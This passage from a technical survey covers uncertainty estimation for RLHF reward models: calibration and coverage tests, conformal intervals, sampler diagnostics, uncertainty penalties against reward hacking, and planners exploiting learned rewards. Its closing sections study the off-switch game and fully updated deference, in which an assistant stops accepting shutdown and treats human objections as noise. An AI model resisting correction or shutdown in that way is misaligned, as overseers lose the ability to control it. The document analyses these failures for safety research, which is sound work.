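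The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of base model mattered most. Starting from Skywork improved accuracy and the confident-true rate. Given how the score is calculated, Skywork's advantage probably comes largely from better features. On plain Qwen3, the two methods with frozen features did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

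For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all configurations, the ECE was typically below 0.1 and the EBCE below 0.04, but the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter model. The study had discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on validation data, so selection explains some of the low values. It deliberately left out reinforcement learning and other downstream uses, so its results don't show which method would best limit overoptimisation.

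### What good calibration can miss

Several useless models pass these tests. A model that gives every response the same reward predicts 50% for every comparison. If the test set contains each pair in both orders, the first response is preferred in exactly half of the comparisons, so the ECE is zero. A model that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every probability has an EBCE of zero.

Bounds with no width can also have a low EBCE. When a prediction is too high in one order, it is too low by the same amount in the other, and the EBCE penalises only one of these errors. Without error bars, the EBCE is therefore half the ECE, so a model with an ECE of 0.02 has an EBCE of 0.01.

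This may matter for the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*. Its interval extends only half a standard deviation on each side, and the calculation omits the logistic weights. Where the data outweigh the prior, the interval is at least eight times narrower than one extending two standard deviations of the correctly weighted Gaussian on each side. A low EBCE is weak evidence that such a narrow interval is wide enough.

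Preference probabilities also stay the same when a constant is added to all the rewards for a prompt, so no calibration score can check the error bar on a single reward. Calibration scores cannot detect problems in directions in which the test data do not vary, either. In the length-and-quality example, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ get the same ECE on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, although their rewards for the long, worthless response differ by 3.

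### A coverage test with a known reward

The direct way to test coverage is to repeat the experiment:

1. Choose a reward function for real prompts and responses, and treat it as the truth. A larger reward model can supply it, once the analyst has rescaled its scores so that the simulated voters are about as consistent as real ones.
2. Draw a vote for each training pair from the Bradley–Terry formula.
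3. Fit the reward model and compute a 95% interval for the reward difference in each of a fixed list of test pairs.
4. Repeat with new training pairs and votes, and count how often each interval contains the true difference.

With 200 repetitions, the standard error on a coverage of 95% is 1.5 percentage points. That many repetitions is practical for a linear head on stored features. For a full network, even 20 repetitions give a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to tell 95% from 60%. Adding test pairs can't replace repetitions, because all the intervals from one fit share the same training data.

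The analyst should keep separate counts for test pairs inside and outside the training range, because a single overall count could hide complete failure on unusual responses if most test pairs were ordinary. The analyst can sort the pairs using the earlier quantity $|g_\perp|$, the size of the part of a pair's gradient that no training comparison informs.

In the length-and-quality example, we can calculate coverage without a simulation. Suppose the true reward is quality alone, and we fit the model to 1,000 comparisons with a margin of 1, as before. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for a response's margin over another with zero length and zero quality. In the last column, the true weights instead follow the standard normal prior, restricted to weights that add up to 1.

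| Approximation | Length 1.5, quality 1.5 | Length 3, quality 0 | Length 3, quality 0, averaged over true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, full matrix | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Laplace, without the logistic weights | 62% | 100% | 95% |
| Laplace, diagonal only | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Frozen feature (length + quality)/2 | 95% | 0% | 8% |

Omitting the logistic weights causes errors in the uncertainty estimates only inside the training range. Tests on ordinary comparisons would miss the errors caused by the diagonal approximation and the frozen feature, because those errors occur only outside that range.

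The middle column also shows why testing with a single true reward is not enough. The full Laplace interval for the long response is nearly the same in every repetition, −2.7 to 5.7, and always contains the true value of 0. If the true weights were $(3,-2)$, the reward would be 9 and the interval would never contain it. Coverage is 95% only when averaged over many plausible true weights, and this average depends on whether the prior is realistic.

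This test can't reveal a wrong model of choice, because its votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. To check for this problem, the analyst can simulate people who have different rewards and cast several votes each, fit the usual model, and see whether coverage of the chosen target falls as the dataset grows.

### Coverage after optimisation

Intervals with correct coverage for each response can have much lower coverage for the response that an optimiser picks. Suppose N responses are equally good, and their predicted rewards have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, so each 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of its prediction. Choosing the highest prediction favours large positive errors, and the chosen interval contains the true reward only if no error exceeds 1.96, which has probability $0.975^N$. Coverage is 67% when choosing from 16 responses and 8% when choosing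 from 100.

Selection reduces coverage most when the responses are equally good. When the true rewards vary much more than the errors, selection mostly finds good responses and coverage falls less. A posterior with a realistic prior also shrinks extreme predictions, which offsets the effect. Optimisation causes a further problem when it reaches responses unlike the training data, because their error bars may have been wrong even before selection.

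To measure both effects, the analyst can extend the synthetic test by selecting the best of N responses, for N = 1, 16, 256 and higher, and recording the coverage at each N. The analyst can also record the average of (predicted − true) divided by the reported standard deviation. If this average grows with N, the errors are growing faster than the error bars. For reinforcement learning, the analyst can take the same measurements on responses sampled at intervals during training.

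### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the model's errors on held-out cases with known answers to set the width of an interval. For 90% coverage with $n$ such cases, the simplest version uses the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest absolute error as the half-width. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. Among all 100 errors, a new case's error is equally likely to have any rank, so it is no larger than this half-width at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

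The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the held-out ones would be equally probable in any order. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a method could meet it while missing every strange response, as long as strange responses make up less than 10% of cases.

Comparison data don't include reward values, so these methods need another target. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* predicts numerical ratings and calibrates the intervals on a fifth of the training data. It acknowledges that a severe shift during optimisation may make the intervals unreliable. In its experiments, it had a lower rating error than all the other methods on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. This shows that the uncertainty separates easier responses from harder ones, but it doesn't test the intervals' widths, because multiplying them all by ten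 would leave the result unchanged. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a one-sided version to put lower bounds on the scores of process reward models, which judge the individual steps of a solution. Its guarantee also needs exchangeability.

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) infer reward differences from choices alone. They build a set of predicted choices that misses the actual choice with probability at most $\gamma$. They then keep every reward difference $d$ under which the choice would fall in the set with probability at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$, where $\alpha>\gamma$. Whenever this rule excludes the true difference, the actual choice falls outside the set with probability above $\gamma/\alpha$. Since the overall probability of a choice falling outside the set is at most $\gamma$, the rule excludes the true difference with probability at most $\alpha$.

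For pairs, the answer is crude. If the set contains only the first response, the result is

$$d\ge\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

and if it contains both responses, $d$ can be anything. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the lower limit is 2.2, but a set that misses only 1% of choices will usually have to contain both responses. There is never an upper limit on how much better the favourite is.

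The guarantee also depends on how accurate the choice model is. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by $\Delta$ on average, the bound on the miss rate rises to $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. In the example, an average difference of two percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 30%.

In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the intervals valid as training changes the language model. A separate language model judges each response, and a small predictor turns the judgement into a reward. At each training step, the method gives more weight to calibration cases whose judgements resemble those of the current responses. They tested eight training rules on a synthetic task with known rewards, in which a small GPT-2 model chose among candidates. Average coverage over training was between 92.6% and 94.4%, depending on the rule, against a target of 90%. The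 intervals were 0.36 to 0.43 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is encouraging, but an average over training could hide a decline near the end. The method also assumes that the same judgement implies the same distribution of true rewards before and after optimisation. This assumption fails if the language model learns to produce responses that the judge overrates. Reweighting can't help if the calibration data contain nothing like the new responses.

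In *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models*, Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo (2025) use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of a posterior's probability that a region holds. They apply conformal prediction to samples from the posterior to guarantee that share. As they point out, this summarises the posterior but does not test whether it is right.

### Checking that a sampler has converged

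If the error bars come from Markov chains, the analyst needs to know whether the chains ran long enough. The usual check compares several chains:

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{\text{variance of the chains' averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}}.$$

An $\hat R$ near 1 means that the chains agree. The check should use rewards rather than weights, because chains can find the same function with different weights. For example, two chains may have the same two neurons in opposite orders, so that a weight averages 1 in one chain and 3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. That weight's $\hat R$ is $\sqrt{1+2/0.01}\approx14$, while every reward has an $\hat R$ of 1.

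*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments on networks for classifying text and images. $\hat R$ was near 1 for most predictions but very large for some weights.

The analyst should check unusual responses as well as typical ones. In the length-and-quality example, Langevin sampling moves so slowly along the flat direction that an analyst who checked only typical responses would stop the run far too early. The checks should also use reward differences so that the undetermined constants cancel.

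A good $\hat R$, even for the right quantities, doesn't prove that the chains have explored the whole posterior. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), one model's outputs had a maximum $\hat R$ of 1.005, but the ratio of divergences to samples was 0.59. A divergence is a numerical failure when the sampler can't follow the posterior's curvature, and it may mean that the chains are missing a region. Changing the sampler's settings improved the diagnostics for the weights without appreciably changing the predictions, which suggests that the divergences did little harm in this case.

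*Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) found that many chains for ReLU networks got stuck near their starting point and predicted worse than a linear regression. Comparing each chain's predictions with those of a linear regression is an easy way to catch this failure. Chains that all start from the same trained reward model may agree only because none has moved far from it, so they should start from separate training runs.

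A sampler can predict well and still misrepresent the posterior's shape. The test on deep linear networks in *From Global to Local* can detect this error, and an analyst can run it before using the sampler on a reward model.

### Symptoms and likely causes

Failures can occur together and partly cancel. For example, if the logistic weights are missing, a multiplier tuned on ordinary comparisons can compensate on those comparisons but still leave the error bars on unusual responses far too narrow. The table lists the most informative signs of failure.

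| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wide error bars on single rewards, narrow ones on differences | An undetermined constant for each prompt | Report differences |
| Error bars that halve when the prior precision quadruples, or double with an ensemble's starting scale | A direction that the data do not inform | Collect comparisons that vary in that direction |
| Sampled weights that fit the training data much worse than the trained weights | A Gaussian that leaves the curve of equivalent weights | Linearise the network |
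| A linearised error bar near zero where the reward's gradient also vanishes | A fit close to a singularity | Sample the posterior for that reward |
| Low coverage inside the training range, worst for lopsided pairs | Missing logistic weights | Use the full Bradley–Terry Hessian |
| Good coverage inside the range, almost none outside | Diagonal curvature, frozen features or errors that ensemble members share | Use the full matrix, or models with different pretraining |
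| Estimates from separate groups of annotators that differ by more than their error bars allow | Correlated votes or real disagreement | Add up gradients by annotator, and model the disagreement |
| Simulated coverage that falls as the dataset grows | A wrong model of choice | Change the model or the target |
| Errors that grow faster than the error bars as N rises | Selection, or responses unlike the training data | Label some of the selected responses |
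| Large $\hat R$ for weights, near 1 for rewards | Usually reordered neurons or another symmetry | Check unusual responses, then ignore the weights |
| Large $\hat R$ for rewards | Short chains, or separate peaks with different rewards | Run longer, and compare the chains' rewards |

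## Acting on uncertain rewards

Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses, and its errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the model overrates the top-scored response by about 1.25 on average. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.1, subtracting it removes only 0.1 of this error. Even subtracting the correct 0.5 would not change which response ranks first, because every score would fall by the same amount. An uncertainty estimate can improve the choice only if it is larger for some responses than for others.

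A correct posterior already accounts for the bias from selecting the highest score. If the true rewards of the 100 responses also varied with standard deviation 0.5, the posterior mean would shrink each score halfway towards the average, and the winner's shrunken score would be right on average. A developer who trusts the posterior and cares only about average quality can therefore pick the response with the highest posterior mean. Penalizing uncertainty makes sense for developers who doubt the posterior, or for whom the harm from a bad response outweighs the benefit of a good one.

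Reinforcement learning also selects for high estimated rewards, because its optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is the penalty weight. With $\tau=0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 makes it about 150 times more likely relative to the others. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces. A small average error on the original model's responses does not guarantee a good policy.

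### Averaging, penalties, worst cases and filters

For example, an ensemble of ten reward models might score two responses to one prompt. All ten give the safe response a score of 1. Eight give the risky response 2 and two give it −1, so its mean score is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Rule | Risky response | Safe response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 1 | Risky |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.2 | 1 | Safe |
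| Lowest score | −1 | 1 | Safe |
| Discard if the standard deviation exceeds 1, then average | Discarded | 1 | Safe |

If each member is equally likely to be right, the risky response is better on average. The cautious rules give up 0.4 on average to avoid a 20% chance of a bad response, which may or may not be worth it.

The lowest score becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. With Gaussian scores, it lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the average for five members and 2.5 below for 100, even though the uncertainty is the same. A filter does not account for how good a response might be. It may also discard every candidate on an unusual prompt, so it needs a fallback such as asking a person.

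### Bonuses and penalties from one formula

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty from the factor $e^{r/\tau}$. They first treat this factor as the probability that a response is "optimal", after shifting rewards so that none exceeds zero. When the reward is uncertain, they average the factor over the posterior. The single reward that would lead to the same policy is then

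$$r_+=\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\tau}\big].$$

The exponential curves upwards, so high possible rewards count for more than low ones. If $\tau=1$ and the reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average of $e$ and $1/e$ is 1.54. Marginalising over the uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward from the mean of 0 to $\log 1.54 \approx 0.43$.

For the penalty, they imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior $p$ with a less favourable distribution $q$ and pays for the change:

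$$r_-=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The same uncertain reward now counts as −0.43. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the two formulas become

$$r_\pm=\mu\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

The pessimistic formula includes the usual ensemble rules as special cases. It approaches the average when $\tau$ is large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is close to zero, and for Gaussian rewards it is a variance penalty. For the risky response in the ten-member example, the formulas give these values:

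| $\tau$ | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Gaussian version of pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

In the last row, the variance penalty pushes the reward far below the lowest score that any member gave.

Bayesian averaging does not require the bonus. The training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior simply replaces the reward with its posterior mean $\mu$. The bonus appears only if one treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as a probability and averages that instead.

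The penalty's size also depends on using the same $\tau$ for the adversary and the language model, which Hahami and colleagues describe as a simplification. With $\tau=0.01$, which some developers use, the variance coefficient would be 50, and a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lose 12.5 points. They report no experiments, only an illustrative plot of a ten-member ensemble, so the paper provides no evidence that this coefficient works better than a tuned one. They recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, although a variance estimate from five members has a typical error of 71%.

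### Penalties that depend on an arbitrary constant

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, but penalizing individual rewards for uncertainty can make the choice of response depend on this constant. For example, if two networks score responses A and B to a prompt, adding 2 to all of the second network's scores for that prompt doesn't change any preference probability.

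| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, original scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, after the shift | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, after the shift | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The penalised score and the lowest score both favour B before the shift and A after it. The variance penalty that helped Yang and colleagues in best-of-N selection is vulnerable to the same reversal.

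It is better to penalise the margin over a reference response $y_0$ to the same prompt, $r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)$, using the variance of that margin. With B as the reference, A has margins of 1.1 and −0.9 whatever the constants are. Their average is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −0.9, so the developer keeps B. With A as the reference, the developer would keep A. The developer switches from the reference only when the alternative is clearly better, which makes sense if the system would have output the reference anyway. The average reward of several responses from the original language model can also serve as the reference.

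### Certifying the sign of an advantage

Some reinforcement learning methods already use reward differences. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so the prompt's constant cancels. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. If an error in the reward model gives an advantage the wrong sign, training can reinforce a response that it should suppress.

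Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the weights of the linear head would have to move to reverse the sign. If response $j$ has advantage $A_j$ and features $\phi_j$, and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average feature vector, the distance is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. For a positive advantage, this subtracts $\varepsilon\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|$. With $\varepsilon=0.15$ and a feature distance of 2, an advantage of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3, and an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.1, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely. The method sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch changes sign, and the tests used shares from 10% to 50%.

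In the experiments, a larger model labelled the comparisons and also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary group-based training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
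| Penalised ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO, which restricts training to familiar responses | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO, a worst case over last-layer uncertainty | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the paper's six settings. For Pythia 1B, an independent judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranked the methods in the same order. The feature distance explains only a small part of the gain for that model, because a version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting small advantages. Ordinary training also peaked at 55.8% before it collapsed to 21.0%, so stopping at the peak would have recovered most of the difference, although a developer without the true score could not easily find it. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the penalty for moving away from the original model was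 very small.

Ono and colleagues also compare their distance with a last-layer Gaussian, by derivation and not by experiment. Under a Laplace approximation with precision matrix $H$, the advantage has standard deviation

$$s_j=\sqrt{(\phi_j-\bar\phi)^\top H^{-1}(\phi_j-\bar\phi)},$$

and the posterior probability that its sign is wrong is $\Phi(-|A_j|/s_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The ratio $|A_j|/s_j$ is what $\Delta_j$ becomes if one measures movements of the head in units of posterior uncertainty. SignCert-PO uses ordinary distance instead, which treats every direction as equally uncertain. Its advantage is that it needs no training data, whereas computing $H$ does.

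The length-and-quality model shows what ordinary distance misses. Both fitted weights are 0.5, and 1,000 comparisons inform only their sum. Consider two responses with an advantage of 0.5:

| Difference from the group average (length, quality) | $\Delta_j$ | $\lvert A_j\rvert/s_j$ | Probability of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 14 | Practically 0 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 36% |

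The second response is less reliable by both measures, but $\Delta_j$ differs between the responses by a factor of about 2 and the Gaussian ratio by a factor of 40. A developer who has the comparisons and a stored feature vector for each response can calculate the second measure with little computation. Nobody has yet tested whether using it in training produces better language models.

### Strong search against a learned reward

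Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when a simulated robot searches hard for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. At each step, the planner samples 256 candidate action sequences near those proposed by a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. It scores the candidates with the reward model and executes the first action of their weighted average. Searching harder means putting more weight on the highest-scoring sequences. The table gives the true return on two robot-arm tasks, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

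| Planner | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planner | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
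| Hard search, ensemble average minus one standard deviation | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Search strength calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The reward model trained on human labels had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, 97%, but led to the worst plans. In 55 of its 300 pairs, the person could not tell the two options apart. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Close pairs matter because the planner mostly chooses among similar candidates. In another case, a model with 88% held-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's candidates.

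Their theorem identifies the relevant error. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers candidate $i$'s weight, and let $s=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}$ measure how strongly it selects among $N$ candidates. If the reward model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ across those candidates, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{predicted gain}-\sigma s .$$

An error that all candidates share cancels, just as the prompt constants do. Suppose the predicted returns are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma=0.5$. Spreading the weight over the best quarter of the candidates gives a predicted gain of 1.27 and $s=1.73$, so the guaranteed gain is 0.40. Picking the single best of 256 gives a predicted gain of 2.8, but $s=16$, so the guaranteed gain is −5.2.

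The guarantee assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors. If the errors were Gaussian and unrelated to the true return, picking the best of 256 candidates would still gain about 2.1 on average. Hard search is dangerous when the errors concentrate on the highest-scoring candidates, as they often did in these experiments.

Estimating $\sigma$ from the spread of the five-member ensemble understated it by a factor of up to 2.8. The calibrated planner instead ranks 100 pairs of its own candidates by true return and searches less if the reward model often ranks them differently. It never failed on these tasks, but it never beat the imitation policy either. When one researcher supplied both the reward model's training labels and the rankings, the planner relied too much on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded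 in every run. These results come from small networks in simulation, with human labels from two people.

### Asking for more labels

Penalties limit the damage from an uncertain reward, whereas new labels can remove the uncertainty. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for the drawer on trajectories that the planner produced. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. With the penalised ensemble, it scored 975, which was better than the imitation policy.

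The gain from new comparisons depends on whether they vary in the undetermined direction. In the length-and-quality model, another 1,000 ordinary comparisons would leave the standard deviation for the long, worthless response at 2.12. If people instead chose between a response that is one unit longer and another that is one unit better, and split about evenly, 10 such labels would reduce the standard deviation to 0.87 and 100 would reduce it to 0.32.

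Other undetermined directions need a different kind of data, or none:

| What is undetermined | Can new comparisons determine it? |
|---|---|
| Two features that always vary together | Yes, with pairs in which they differ by unequal amounts |
| The gap between unconnected groups of responses to one prompt | Yes, with a comparison that links them |
| A direction in which all available candidates are alike | Only after generating more varied candidates |
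| The constant for each prompt | Not with comparisons within a prompt; comparisons across prompts fix the constants relative to each other |
| The overall level of the rewards | No; it needs ratings against a fixed standard |
| The unit of reward | No; it is a convention |
| A symmetry of the network's weights | No, and no prediction depends on it |
| A bias that affects every label in the same way | No; it needs another source of evidence |

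Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show how to divide a labelling budget among directions that comparisons can inform. They generate many responses per prompt, which is cheap, and select the pairs worth showing to people. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation, in which the language model's own probabilities define an implicit reward. They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss from imperfect training, and both are proportional to

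$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $I$ measures how much each direction affects the language model's output, $\Sigma$ measures how much the chosen pairs vary in each direction, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$ on the directions where $\Sigma$ is not zero. Suppose one direction matters nine times as much as another, and a fraction $q$ of equally informative pairs goes to the first and the rest to the second. The objective is then proportional to $9/q+1/(1-q)$. This expression is smallest at $q=\tfrac34$, where it equals 16, compared with 20 for an even split.

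Minimising this formula without a constraint can select a design that leaves an identifiable direction untested. A direction that receives no comparisons has a zero in $\Sigma$, so it also has a zero in $\Sigma^\dagger$ and adds nothing to the formula. With $q=1$ the formula gives 9, which makes this design look best even though it never tests the second direction. Han and colleagues exclude such designs by assuming that the chosen pairs cover every identifiable direction, and anyone using the criterion has to enforce this condition.

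In a simulation with 12 features, the method reduced the loss by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method. Choosing responses by their probability under the original language model did badly. With dialogue data and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the pairs the method selected gave higher win rates than arbitrary pairs at both reported budgets. However, arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline, and the experiment used existing labels.

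### Deference under uncertainty

The most ambitious use of reward uncertainty is to make an AI assistant accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U>0$, so deferring is worth

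$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb E[U],0\big).$$

The robot never loses by deferring, and it gains if $U$ could have either sign. If its belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, deferring is worth 1.40 and acting is worth 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, deferring is worth only 1.004.

Small changes to the game remove such a thin margin. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 1.22 in the first case but 0.90 in the second, so the more confident robot acts without asking. A small penalty for taking up the person's time has the same effect. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on these games, describes another problem that arises in repeated rounds. A robot told to switch off after its first proposal learns that the proposal was bad, but it may stay on because it has other actions to suggest. Giving the person a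 third option, "wait", restores obedience in that example.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version in which the assistant learns the person's utility from comparisons. The paper proves that if the person can make mistakes, the assistant stays under supervision only if it models its uncertainty. An ordinary reward model is defective in this respect because it gives the assistant a single predicted utility, so the assistant would treat every refusal of a seemingly good action as human error.

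The main objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the assistant loses its incentive to accept shutdown once it has learned all it can. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. People might tell the assistant to accept shutdown because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But by its own judgment, the assistant would do better to observe them, learn what they know and then carry on. After that, a shutdown request gives it no new information.

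If the assistant has learned people's preferences correctly, its refusal to defer does little harm, since it does what they want anyway. The difficulty is then in learning those preferences correctly. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human error is manageable if the assistant knows exactly how people err, and that the trouble comes from a wrong model of people or a prior that rules out their true values. The assistant would then become certain of a pseudo-true reward and treat objections as noise. Critics say this is the case in which deference was supposed to protect people.

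### Uncertainty that never goes away

The assistant never becomes certain along flat directions. This answers the objection only if the remaining uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to defer, which depends on the direction.

Uncertainty about which of several equivalent weights is correct doesn't affect which action is best, since they all give the same reward. Uncertainty about the constant added to every response's reward for a prompt doesn't matter when the assistant is choosing between responses, but it does when the alternative is to do nothing. When people allow or stop an action, they compare it with doing nothing, so their decisions provide information about the constant that comparisons between responses lack.

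Uncertainty about length and quality affects decisions. The long, worthless response has an expected margin of 1.5 over an empty response. Letting a well-informed person decide raises the expected value to 1.80, a gain of 0.30. For the typical response with the same expected reward, the gain is almost zero. Each answer from the person also reduces this uncertainty, so after enough answers, further questions add little.

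People may instead be unable to judge the matter, for example because they can't see a flaw in the response. The uncertainty then remains, but asking them doesn't help. If the person's decision were no better than a coin toss, deferring would be worth 0.75 and acting 1.5, so an assistant that maximises expected reward would act. A flat direction therefore supports deference only while it affects the decision and people can still provide information about it. An assistant that keeps meeting new kinds of situation may keep finding such directions, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

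A pessimistic assistant would stay cautious for longer. If it subtracts one standard deviation from the long response's margin over doing nothing, the result is −0.62, and the assistant holds back for as long as the uncertainty lasts, whether or not anyone can resolve it. This caution comes from the penalty and the prior. Quadrupling the prior precision lowers the standard deviation to 1.07 and raises the penalised margin to 0.43, so the assistant goes ahead on the same comparisons.
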